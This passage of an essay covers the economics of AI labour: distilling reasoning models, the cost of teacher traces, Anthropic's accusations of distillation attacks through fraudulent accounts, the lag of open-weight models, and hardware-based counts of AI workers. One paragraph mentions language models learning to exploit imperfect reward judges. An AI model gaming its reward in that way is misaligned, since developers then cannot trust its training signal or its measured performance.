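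In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer examples. They collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them, and kept 1,000. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then selected from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning a version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, about the same as DeepSeek achieved with direct reinforcement learning. It reached 56.7 per cent when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The teacher scored 60.0 per cent, one more problem out of 30.

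Only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 traces had correct answers, so checking answers seems to matter less than expected when the set is small. The choice of questions mattered more, since selecting them at random, or by length or diversity alone, gave much worse results. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the pretrained model already had a latent ability to reason. If so, a small set of traces can bring out an ability the student nearly has, but may not add one that its pretraining did not support.

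### When a teacher is worth using

Busbridge and colleagues tested the first method on models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured how well each student predicted text. Distillation beat ordinary training only if the student's training budget was below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. A developer who would train a teacher only to produce one student gets a better student by using the same compute to train it directly.

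Running the teacher can take more compute than training the student. Training a model takes about three times as much compute per parameter as running it, so running a teacher ten times the student's size over the student's training data takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. The developer can avoid rerunning the teacher for each new student by storing the teacher's probabilities and reusing them.

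The developer of a human-level AI would normally meet the second condition, since it would want the expensive system anyway. The first is harder to judge because developers train some small commercial models on trillions of tokens, far more than these experiments used, and the thresholds may not apply to fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

### Agents and long tasks

A student model working on a long task makes mistakes that its teacher didn't make, and soon reaches situations that the teacher's traces don't cover. Keeping only clean successes can make this worse. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that this filter can remove examples of an agent noticing and recovering from an error, and suggests keeping some failed decisions together with their corrections.

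Developers can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task and the teacher guides it from wherever it ends up. *SCAD* (2026) has a teacher give feedback on individual steps but still trains the student to succeed at the end, because a series of sensible-looking steps can add up to a failure. When traces are too long for the student's context, *KLong* (2026) cuts them into overlapping pieces and repeats the opening material in each.

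*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter agent matched the performance of trillion-parameter models after training on long tasks and on-policy distillation across six domains. The smaller model needs about a 29th of the memory for its weights. The compute saving could be much smaller, because many trillion-parameter models use only a small share of their parameters for each token.

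According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), Anthropic found that student models trained on complete reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Those trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 per cent, which means 44 per cent more failures. This is good evidence that distillation works for programming agents, but it may not extend to most office work, which lacks the automatic tests that come with these tasks.

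### Repeating the process

A model can also act as its own teacher. It first uses a lot of test-time compute to find better answers than it would give immediately. The developer trains it to give those answers directly, then repeats the process on the improved model with the same amount of test-time compute.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2017, showed that this loop can produce large gains. It started from random play and, like AlphaZero, searched before each move. Each search ran 1,600 simulations, and the network learned to predict both the move the search preferred and the winner of the game. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

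A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Its network alone, without search, was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had needed search on 176 GPUs to beat the European champion in 2015. Training had therefore replaced nearly all the search needed for that level of play. But the network without search was still 2,130 points weaker than the full program, so it would almost never have won a game against it. The loop greatly reduced the test-time compute needed for a fixed level of play, but the best play still needed a lot of it.

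The evidence for language models is more limited. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. If a developer could train the model to score 86.7 per cent at the first attempt, with answers of the same length, each problem would take a sixteenth of the compute. DeepSeek carried out part of such a loop when it built R1. It filtered a model's own outputs, fine-tuned on them and then did more reinforcement learning.

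Researchers have tried similar methods on agents. *OPID* (2026) extracts skills from an agent's completed runs and trains the agent to act as it would if shown the relevant skill. In *From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (2026), an agent explores websites with help from notes on its earlier failures or from another model. The developer keeps the runs that finish the task and trains the agent to do the same without help.

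The loop depends on a reliable way to recognise better answers. The rules of Go provide one, but a language model can learn to exploit an imperfect judge. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It did use them for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer use risked the model learning to exploit them.

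The loop doesn't automatically make answers shorter either. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as its scores improved, and a student that copies long traces will write long traces too. In that case, distillation lowers the cost of each token but not the number of tokens. A developer who wants both savings also has to favour short traces. Nobody seems to know how many rounds of the loop would keep improving a model at ordinary office work.

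### What the student loses

Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher model improved, the student matched it less closely and eventually got worse, an effect they call the capacity gap. The best teacher for a very small model may therefore be one of moderate ability. Developers might have to distill the first human-level AI into a model of intermediate size, then use that model to teach the cheapest successors.

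Students also tend to lose more on work unlike their training examples. The s1 model, whose questions were mostly mathematical, beat OpenAI's o1-preview by 12 percentage points on AIME but trailed it by 14 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. With 800,000 examples, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came closer to its teacher, but its gap was also wider in science:

| Test | R1 | Distilled 32-billion-parameter model |
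|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 72.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 62.1% |

These are still tests with short answers, so a distilled model will probably do somewhat worse at a real job than its scores imply. It may be affordable for the tasks its developer distilled it for long before it can replace a whole worker.

### When the traces pay for themselves

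Somebody has to pay the teacher to produce the traces. If the developer needs n good traces, each attempt by the teacher costs C, a share p of attempts pass the check, and training the student costs F, then

break-even number of tasks = (n × C/p + F) / saving per task

Suppose the teacher is the $2,400-an-hour AI and each task takes it an hour. The developer chooses hard tasks for the training set, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, so the teacher passes only half. The student costs $20 an attempt. Automatic tests identify the successes for almost nothing, and a person would charge $50. The student's pass rates below are invented:

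| | Small set | Large set |
|---|---|---|
| Good traces | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of running the teacher | $4.8 million | $480 million |
| Cost of training the student | $0.2 million | $20 million |
| Student's pass rate on ordinary tasks | 50% | 80% |
| Student's cost per success | $40 | $25 |
| Saving per task, compared with a person | $10 | $25 |
| Tasks needed to break even | 500,000 | 20 million |

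At 2,000 hours a year, the small set pays for itself after 250 work-years and the large one after 10,000. That is a lot of work for one company but very little for the whole remote labour market. If the student does a billion tasks, the large set adds only 50 cents to the cost of each.

The large set costs $495 million more than the small one and saves another $15 per task, so it becomes the better choice after 33 million tasks. A developer could start with the small set and pay for the large one only if enough customers came.

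The saving should be measured against the teacher's price only for work that somebody would otherwise have paid the teacher to do. If every task is counted as saving nearly $2,400, the large set appears to pay for itself after about 210,000 tasks. Most of that saving is imaginary, because few employers would have bought those tasks at $2,400.

If a person has to review each of the student's attempts, at $20 per review, the cost per success rises to $80 for the student trained on the small set and $50 for the one trained on the large set. Neither student then saves money, however many tasks it does.

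### Disputes over copying

A rival can avoid most of these costs by buying the teacher's answers instead of training its own frontier model. Developers therefore restrict access. When OpenAI launched o1, it showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it, because student models still learned a good deal from summaries.

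Contracts are another barrier. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, of which MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic said some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, so the alleged copying went beyond collecting traces. Anthropic also called distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models, and Fortune (2026) described the line between copying and standard industry practice as part of the dispute.

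Anthropic's accusations grew during the year. In June, it blamed operators linked to Alibaba for a further campaign (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). It has accused seven laboratories in all (The Hacker News, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*).

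The NSA, CISA and FBI went further that month in a joint advisory, which named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory isn't reliable in every detail. It says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by copying models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much of a model's ability came from copying. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale's September report for Tom's Hardware.

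In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had reduced harvested data by 90 to 99 per cent. The measures include limits on access to Claude's reasoning, classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and charges for blocked requests. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

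Cutting the 151 million exchanges by 99 per cent might still leave enough to be useful. The remaining 1.5 million would be nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its student models, though many would contain no useful reasoning. Copiers can also buy records of other people's conversations, a practice Martindale describes as harder to stop.

### How far open-weight models trail

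Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how long a developer can charge a premium for an ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier releases had similar lags of 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3).

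The lag grows between releases. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model and was 93 days behind. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on task length, which means the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as those the best open models could handle.

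These figures may be too favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Distillation aimed at well-known tests could cause this difference, as could training on leaked questions. The lags also start from a closed model's public release, so they leave out any time its developer used it privately before then.

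If human-level AI followed the same pattern, a downloadable version would appear three to ten months after the first public release. This would reduce how much sellers could charge above their running costs, but it wouldn't by itself make the system affordable, because an open model with the same ability could still be expensive to run. The lag could lengthen if defences against unauthorised distillation hold. Kimi K3.1 Pro is weak evidence on whether they will, because its weights came out only 23 days after Anthropic announced its new measures.

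## Counting how many AI workers the hardware could run

Even if a human-level AI costs less than a human worker's wage, the supply of chips limits how much work it can do. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million simultaneous sessions of the leading models, or about 1.9 billion of a cheaper model. A year earlier, its estimates for OpenAI alone ranged from 100,000 to 80 million workers. These estimates cover different chips and assume very different amounts of computation per worker.

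### The procedure

The calculation itself is short:

workers = chips × share used for inference × output per chip / output one worker uses

Suppose a company has a million chips, uses 40 per cent of them for inference and gets a daily average of 1,000 tokens a second from each. That comes to about 35 trillion tokens a day. If a day's work takes 240,000 tokens, Epoch AI's figure based on human thinking speed, the chips can do the work of 144 million people. If it takes 8 million tokens, the high end of GPT-5's use on METR's software tasks, they can do the work of only 4.3 million.

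Which chips to count depends on who can run the model. A developer that has just trained a human-level AI can use its own chips, but its rivals will be using theirs. If the model's weights leaked and anyone could run it, most of the world's AI chips would count. The number of workers also depends on the share of those chips used to run the model. A developer that keeps half its chips for training the next model can run only half as many workers.

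Forecasters usually convert different chips to a common unit, such as Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A conversion based on FLOP/s works better for training than for long agent sessions, which depend more on memory.

### Epoch AI's count for 2027

Epoch AI's Jason Li started from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. As Li and Bye explain in their summary, Li used projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips they could supply. Li then multiplied that number by the number of agents each chip could run at once, counting each uninterrupted model session, such as one of Claude Code, as one agent.

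Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. Much of that range comes from differences between models. In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, Elliot Stewart reports 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5, the lowest of the five models in the study, and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the highest.

The DeepSeek figure relies on tests of how many sessions a chip can serve. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes one such test, which replays the work of real programming agents and counts how many a system can run while keeping each one fast enough. NVIDIA reports results at 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 57.5 agents per GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li used a similar figure, 1.9 billion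 agents would require about 33 million GB300s.

With 33 million chips, the frontier range works out to one to five agents per chip. That seems plausible, because the hypothetical server used earlier to explain token costs could hold 38 long sessions on eight chips, or just under five per chip. If that range is right, a frontier agent would need 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one running on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

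The number of agents per chip also depends on how much text each agent has to keep available. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a median input of 88,000 tokens in replayed programming sessions, with a tenth of inputs above 272,000. If the cache limits the number of sessions, agents with three times as much text need about three times as many chips.

Treating all the memory as if it were in GB300s could also make the count too high. An older H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, nearly three quarters as much as a B200, but according to Wccftech it ran only 1.4 agents in the same test, about a fortieth as many as a GB300. Memory in older or less efficient chips will therefore support far fewer agents than the same amount in GB300s. The error is probably modest over the whole period, since most of the memory should go into newer chips.

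### From agents to working hours

An agent can run for all 168 hours of a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Each agent therefore runs for as many hours as 4.2 employees work:

33 million × 168/40 = 139 million

171 million × 168/40 = 718 million

Epoch AI uses this conversion to estimate that the agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time workers. By the same conversion, 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 8 billion workers. For comparison, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

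The factor of 4.2 applies only if the agents have work at night and at weekends. Long programming or research tasks can fill those hours, but answering customers mostly can't. If all the demand came during the same 40 hours each week, the chips could replace only 33 to 171 million workers. Serving customers in different time zones would spread out the demand somewhat.

The count also assumes that every chip runs agents at full load. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* says the test measures only steady periods in which all the agents are active, so it leaves out quiet hours and faults. Developers also need chips for training and experiments. If 20 per cent of the capacity ran agents, they would work as many hours as 28 to 144 million workers.

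Even 20 per cent may be too high an estimate of the share of chips running the leading developers' models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they kept that share and used 44 per cent of it for inference, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, about 9 to 13 per cent of the chips would run their models. Li's range would then fall to between 3 and 23 million agents.

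### The revenue check

Li and Bye compare the count with what customers might pay. If 20 per cent of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold annually, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, which they could earn with 4 to 8 per cent of the compute at current prices.

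The comparison suggests that customers aren't on course to buy that much agent time, though it doesn't test whether the chips could run so many agents. Unless demand grows faster than it has so far or prices fall, many of the chips will be used for something else. Li and Bye leave open the possibility of a glut.

In a comment on the summary, Duane McMullen objected that prices have been halving every quarter, so current prices are a poor guide to 2027. The objection is reasonable, but revenue per chip wouldn't necessarily halve at the same rate. Part of the fall in price comes from models that need less hardware, which lets each chip serve more agents.

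The revenue figures also imply an hourly price for agents. Twenty per cent of 33 to 171 million agents, running all year, would work 58 to 300 billion hours. Customers would then pay $9 to $92 an hour, depending on which end of the revenue range is paired with which end of the hours range. Near the top of that price range, an agent would have to do nearly two hours of a person's work every hour to compete with a $50 hourly wage.

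### Counts for a single developer

Davidson made an early estimate of how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips that trained it. He assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, which requires chips delivering 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 10^12 FLOP per token, those chips could process 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a much larger workforce for the first human-level AI, perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He expected companies to have far more chips by then, and he expected better algorithms to keep the cost per token roughly constant as models improved.

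Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of OpenAI's workforce starts from 19 trillion tokens a day, a figure that combines two methods. The first uses the hardware. OpenAI had chips equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used about 480,000 of them for inference, at 5 to 30 per cent of their maximum speed, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second uses the 4 billion messages that ChatGPT was probably sending each day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for customers who use the models through their own software, the total is 20 trillion. The 19 trillion figure therefore partly reflects how much people used OpenAI's models, and the chips might have been able to produce more.

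The number of workers then depends on how many tokens each one uses. Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate combines human thinking speed with GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many AI researchers a leading company could run in 2027. It accompanies *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. Dean expected the company to have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and to run these researchers on 6 per cent of that share. In the summary, Dean predicts about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of the year. The detailed table for the last quarter lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is only about half as much total output, even if each token counts as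 a whole word.

Dean's count also depends on the scenario's assumptions that the company has chips designed for inference and that AI-driven research shrinks the best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while making it much more capable. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that they considered 2027 the single most likely year for such progress, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

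### Why the counts differ

The last column of this table converts each result into full-time workers at 40 hours a week. Epoch AI's token-based estimates for OpenAI assume eight hours a day, seven days a week, so they increase by a factor of 7/5. The other counts assume continuous running, so they increase by a factor of 4.2.

| Count | Hardware | What one worker uses | Published result | Full-time workers, by hours |
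|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | One training cluster | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 | 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI, brain-based | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 10^15 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 0.4 million |
| The same, software tasks | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million | 3 to 34 million |
| The same, thinking speed | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million | 110 million |
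| Dean, late 2027 | 1 million H100-equivalents | One session at 430 tokens a second | 600,000 | 2.5 million |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | About 33 million GB300s | One session | 33 to 171 million | 140 to 720 million |
| The same, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 33 million GB300s | One session | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

Hardware explains much of the difference between Epoch AI's two studies. Dean rates the B200, a close relative of the GB300, at 2.5 H100s. On that basis, Li's 33 million chips equal about 83 million H100s, or 170 times what OpenAI was using for inference in 2025. With that much hardware, the median of 7 million workers would rise to 1.2 billion, or 1.7 billion on a 40-hour week. Li's frontier estimate is 2 to 12 times lower, a fairly small gap for such different methods.

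The amount each worker uses explains most of the spread within the 2025 study, because all its figures start from the same chips.

Dean's and Li's estimates are surprisingly close for both hardware and sessions. Dean projected that manufacturers would produce the equivalent of 96 million H100s from 2025 to 2027, close to the 83 million implied by Li's count. The AI researchers in Dean's projection use about 1 per cent of the world's chips at the end of 2027. If all the chips ran the same model in the same way, they could run about 60 million copies, within Li's range for frontier models.

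Dean and Li differ mainly in how they account for speed. Dean assumes people think at about 10 tokens a second, so a copy running at 430 tokens a second thinks 43 times as fast as a person. If each copy counts as 43 workers, the 2.5 million copies in the table equal about 110 million workers. Li counts a session as one worker for each hour it runs, however fast it is.

### Fast copies and many copies

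A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Dean calculates both extremes for 1,000 of the inference chips the company might have in 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. After some memory is set aside, each chip has 11 terabytes left for caches, enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens. At this slow extreme, the 1,000 chips can run 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens a second.

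To get the fastest copies, the company could spread the model over groups of 10 chips and have each group serve only 10 sessions. This would give it 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but there would be only 1/440 as many, so total output would fall about 15-fold. Multiplying the largest number of copies by the highest speed would therefore overstate what the chips can do by a factor of 30.

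The estimate of 440,000 slow copies depends heavily on the assumption of 20,000 tokens per session. At the median of 88,000 tokens that SemiAnalysis found in programming sessions, each chip would have room for only 100 sessions, and the number of slow copies would fall to 100,000. A more compact cache could offset some of this drop.

Speed is most useful when each step of a task depends on the one before. At 50 times human speed, a single copy could get through a year of such reasoning in about a week, and adding more slow copies wouldn't finish it any sooner. But much work involves waiting. If a task takes a person ten hours, two of them spent waiting for tests to run, a copy that thinks 50 times as fast still needs more than two hours, so it finishes the task less than five times as fast. The chips can serve other sessions during the wait.

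The gain from speed therefore varies with the type of work, and a single speed multiplier for the whole workforce would hide this. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* puts the number of digital employees at 6.8 million and estimates that they could produce as much code and documents as 68 to 680 million people. According to the paper, agents would be no faster than people, and sometimes slower, at work that involves clicking through ordinary desktop programs.

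Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results.

### From hours to accepted work

To turn these counts into worker-equivalents, a forecaster needs to know how much accepted work an agent does in an hour, which can be roughly estimated from token use. An agent that writes 20 to 60 tokens a second produces 72,000 to 216,000 tokens an hour, while GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million for a software task that takes a person an hour. At those rates, an agent would do between 4 minutes and a little over 2 hours of a programmer's work in an hour. Newer models may need fewer tokens, but this estimate leaves out failed attempts.

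If 20 per cent of Li's hardware runs frontier agents, and each hour of running produces half an hour of accepted work, the 140 to 720 million workers become 14 to 72 million worker-equivalents. That is a tenth of the original estimate, though still a very large workforce. Both assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

People may also have to check the work. GDPval's reviewers took 27 per cent as long to check a task as the experts took to do it. At that pace, checking the output of 14 to 72 million worker-equivalents would take about 4 to 19 million people, even if they reviewed only the work that was eventually accepted. Automatic tests could do some of this checking for programming.

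The conversion works only for tasks the agents can do. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in November, so today's agents can't simply fill millions of whole jobs. Suppose they could do 60 per cent of every knowledge worker's job, and people had to do the rest. If the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States spent all their time on the remaining 40 per cent, they and the agents could complete 2.5 times as much work as before. The agents would be doing the work of 150 million people, and any additional agents would be idle until agents could do more of the job or more people joined the work.

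## Finding what limits the growth of inference capacity

Over the latest year Epoch AI has measured, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The supply of fast memory and advanced packaging limited chip production in 2025. Advanced packaging is the step that joins processors and memory into a finished chip. If the leading developers keep expanding at their recent pace, money will probably become the tighter limit around the end of the decade.

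### How to find the limit

Inference capacity needs processors, high-bandwidth memory, packaging, electricity, buildings and money. The scarcest of these sets the total:

capacity = the smallest value of (supply of an input / amount needed per unit of capacity)

Each input has two growth rates, one for its supply and one for the computing power that each unit of it provides. If spending on chips grows 70 per cent a year and each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power every year, the amount of computing power bought grows 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3).

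An input that is plentiful today can become the limit later. When use grows faster than supply,

years until it runs out = log(supply / use) / log(growth in use / growth in supply)

Suppose data centres use a fifth of the electricity they could get. If their consumption doubles every year and the supply grows 20 per cent a year, the surplus lasts 3.2 years.

Prices are a better guide than growth rates to which input limits capacity, since the scarce input is usually the one whose price is rising. Growth rates alone can't identify the limit because companies buy memory, processors and power together. A company that can't get memory also orders fewer processors and less power, so growth in all three slows at once.

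Some limits take much longer to relieve than others. Chip and memory factories usually take years to build, so a shortage can continue long after manufacturers decide to expand. Installing finished chips is much faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

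### Current growth rates

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| The same, latest year | 2.6 times |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips | 4.0 to 4.5 times |
| Capacity for running agents, latest year | 4.6 times |
| Power needs of the leading AI supercomputers | 2.0 times |
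| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7 times |
| Tokens processed worldwide | about 10 times |

The 3.3-fold average comes from Epoch AI's data on chip sales and includes an exceptional year. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that quarterly additions of computing power grew at a rate of about sixfold a year in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, total capacity will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too. Three years of growth at that rate would multiply capacity by 16, compared with 36 at the 3.3-fold rate.

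The lower rate seems better for a forecast. Growth may even have slowed further, though Epoch AI finds that the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. As evidence against a slowdown, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments from Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, doubled in one quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

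### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026). This measure leaves out memory, which long agent sessions depend on.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. How many agents a chip can serve depends partly on the size of its memory and on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it fetches data from that memory. Fast links between chips let a large model be spread across many of them.

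In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales to get the two growth rates for the latest year. Inference capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 and total arithmetic speed by a factor of 2.6, so the average unit of arithmetic speed supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Newer chips have evidently improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic.

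A separate estimate of memory bandwidth supports this. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each type and found that the total grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The hardest part was separating Nvidia's H100 and H200, which the company reports together although they have different memory. Epoch AI used six pieces of public evidence to estimate when sales moved from one to the other. Some of the chips counted may not be running yet.

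Inference capacity probably can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if arithmetic keeps growing more slowly. Once chips have enough memory bandwidth for their arithmetic, capacity can grow only as fast as FLOP/s, which is 2.6-fold a year. Three years of growth would multiply capacity by 97 at the faster rate and by 18 at the slower one, so a forecast that goes beyond the next year or two should include the slower rate.

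### Memory and packaging

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the supply of processors did. More processor factories would therefore have done little to raise output that year.

Memory was still scarce in late 2026. Elmeleegy (2026), writing for Nvidia in *More Performance From Every Byte*, describes tightening supply and rising prices, and expects both to continue in the near term. Nvidia has responded by getting more work out of each chip's memory. Between its Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin systems, HBM per chip rose only about 3 per cent, while Elmeleegy reports that agent output per dollar rose by up to 30 times on SemiAnalysis' AgentX test.

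That is the manufacturer's best case, and output per dollar isn't the same as output per gigabyte. Still, it suggests that counts of agents based on memory shipments, such as Li's for 2027, could be too low if they don't account for new chips using memory more efficiently than old ones.

Operators can also move stored text out of HBM. SemiAnalysis describes systems that keep part of the key-value cache in ordinary computer memory or on solid-state drives and bring it back when an agent needs it. This relieves the shortage of HBM but increases demand for the other kinds of memory. Downing warns that agents' growing caches could also worsen an existing shortage of ordinary memory.

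### Power, buildings and money

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the chips in Epoch AI's sales data then had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. They would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the data centres around them.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore improved by about 25 per cent a year. If the world's chips follow the same pattern, a power demand of 10 gigawatts will grow to 40 in two years.

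Finding places to build may be harder than this arithmetic implies, because data centres have become a political issue in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart say 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone there since 2022. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that 13 states have 70 per cent of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2028. Ten of those states elected governors in November, and nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new construction. A pause would probably have little effect on 2027, when much of the new capacity will come from projects already under way, but it could delay or move some of the capacity planned for 2028.

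Finance has grown more slowly than anything else in the table. According to Epoch AI's May article on the frontier labs, the largest cloud companies' capital spending is growing by 70 per cent a year, which brings total AI investment close to an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is almost 1 per cent of gross world product, and the spending uses up most of those companies' operating profits.

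Some developers have also promised to buy far more computing than they can pay for from current revenue. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026) reports that nearly all of the $895 billion Anthropic has committed to spend is for compute. Spread over a decade, the commitments would cost about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

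Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent, but a year at 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold and take the annualised figure past $300 billion. Anthropic could afford those commitments if growth continued at close to that rate, but they would be very hard to meet if it stopped.

### The shortage of 2026

In May, Epoch AI tested whether demand for tokens was about to exceed supply. It calculated how many tokens the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. It then checked its method against 111 test runs of the model's predecessor and lowered the estimate by more than a third.

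For demand, Epoch AI cited an estimate by the publication Exponential View that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI compared this directly with the number of tokens the chips could write. But the 5 billion probably includes the tokens that models read, which make up most of the traffic. The table below removes them, assuming in each row that all requests have the same length:

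| Tokens read and written per request | Writing capacity per second | Tokens written per second | Capacity / demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 36 |
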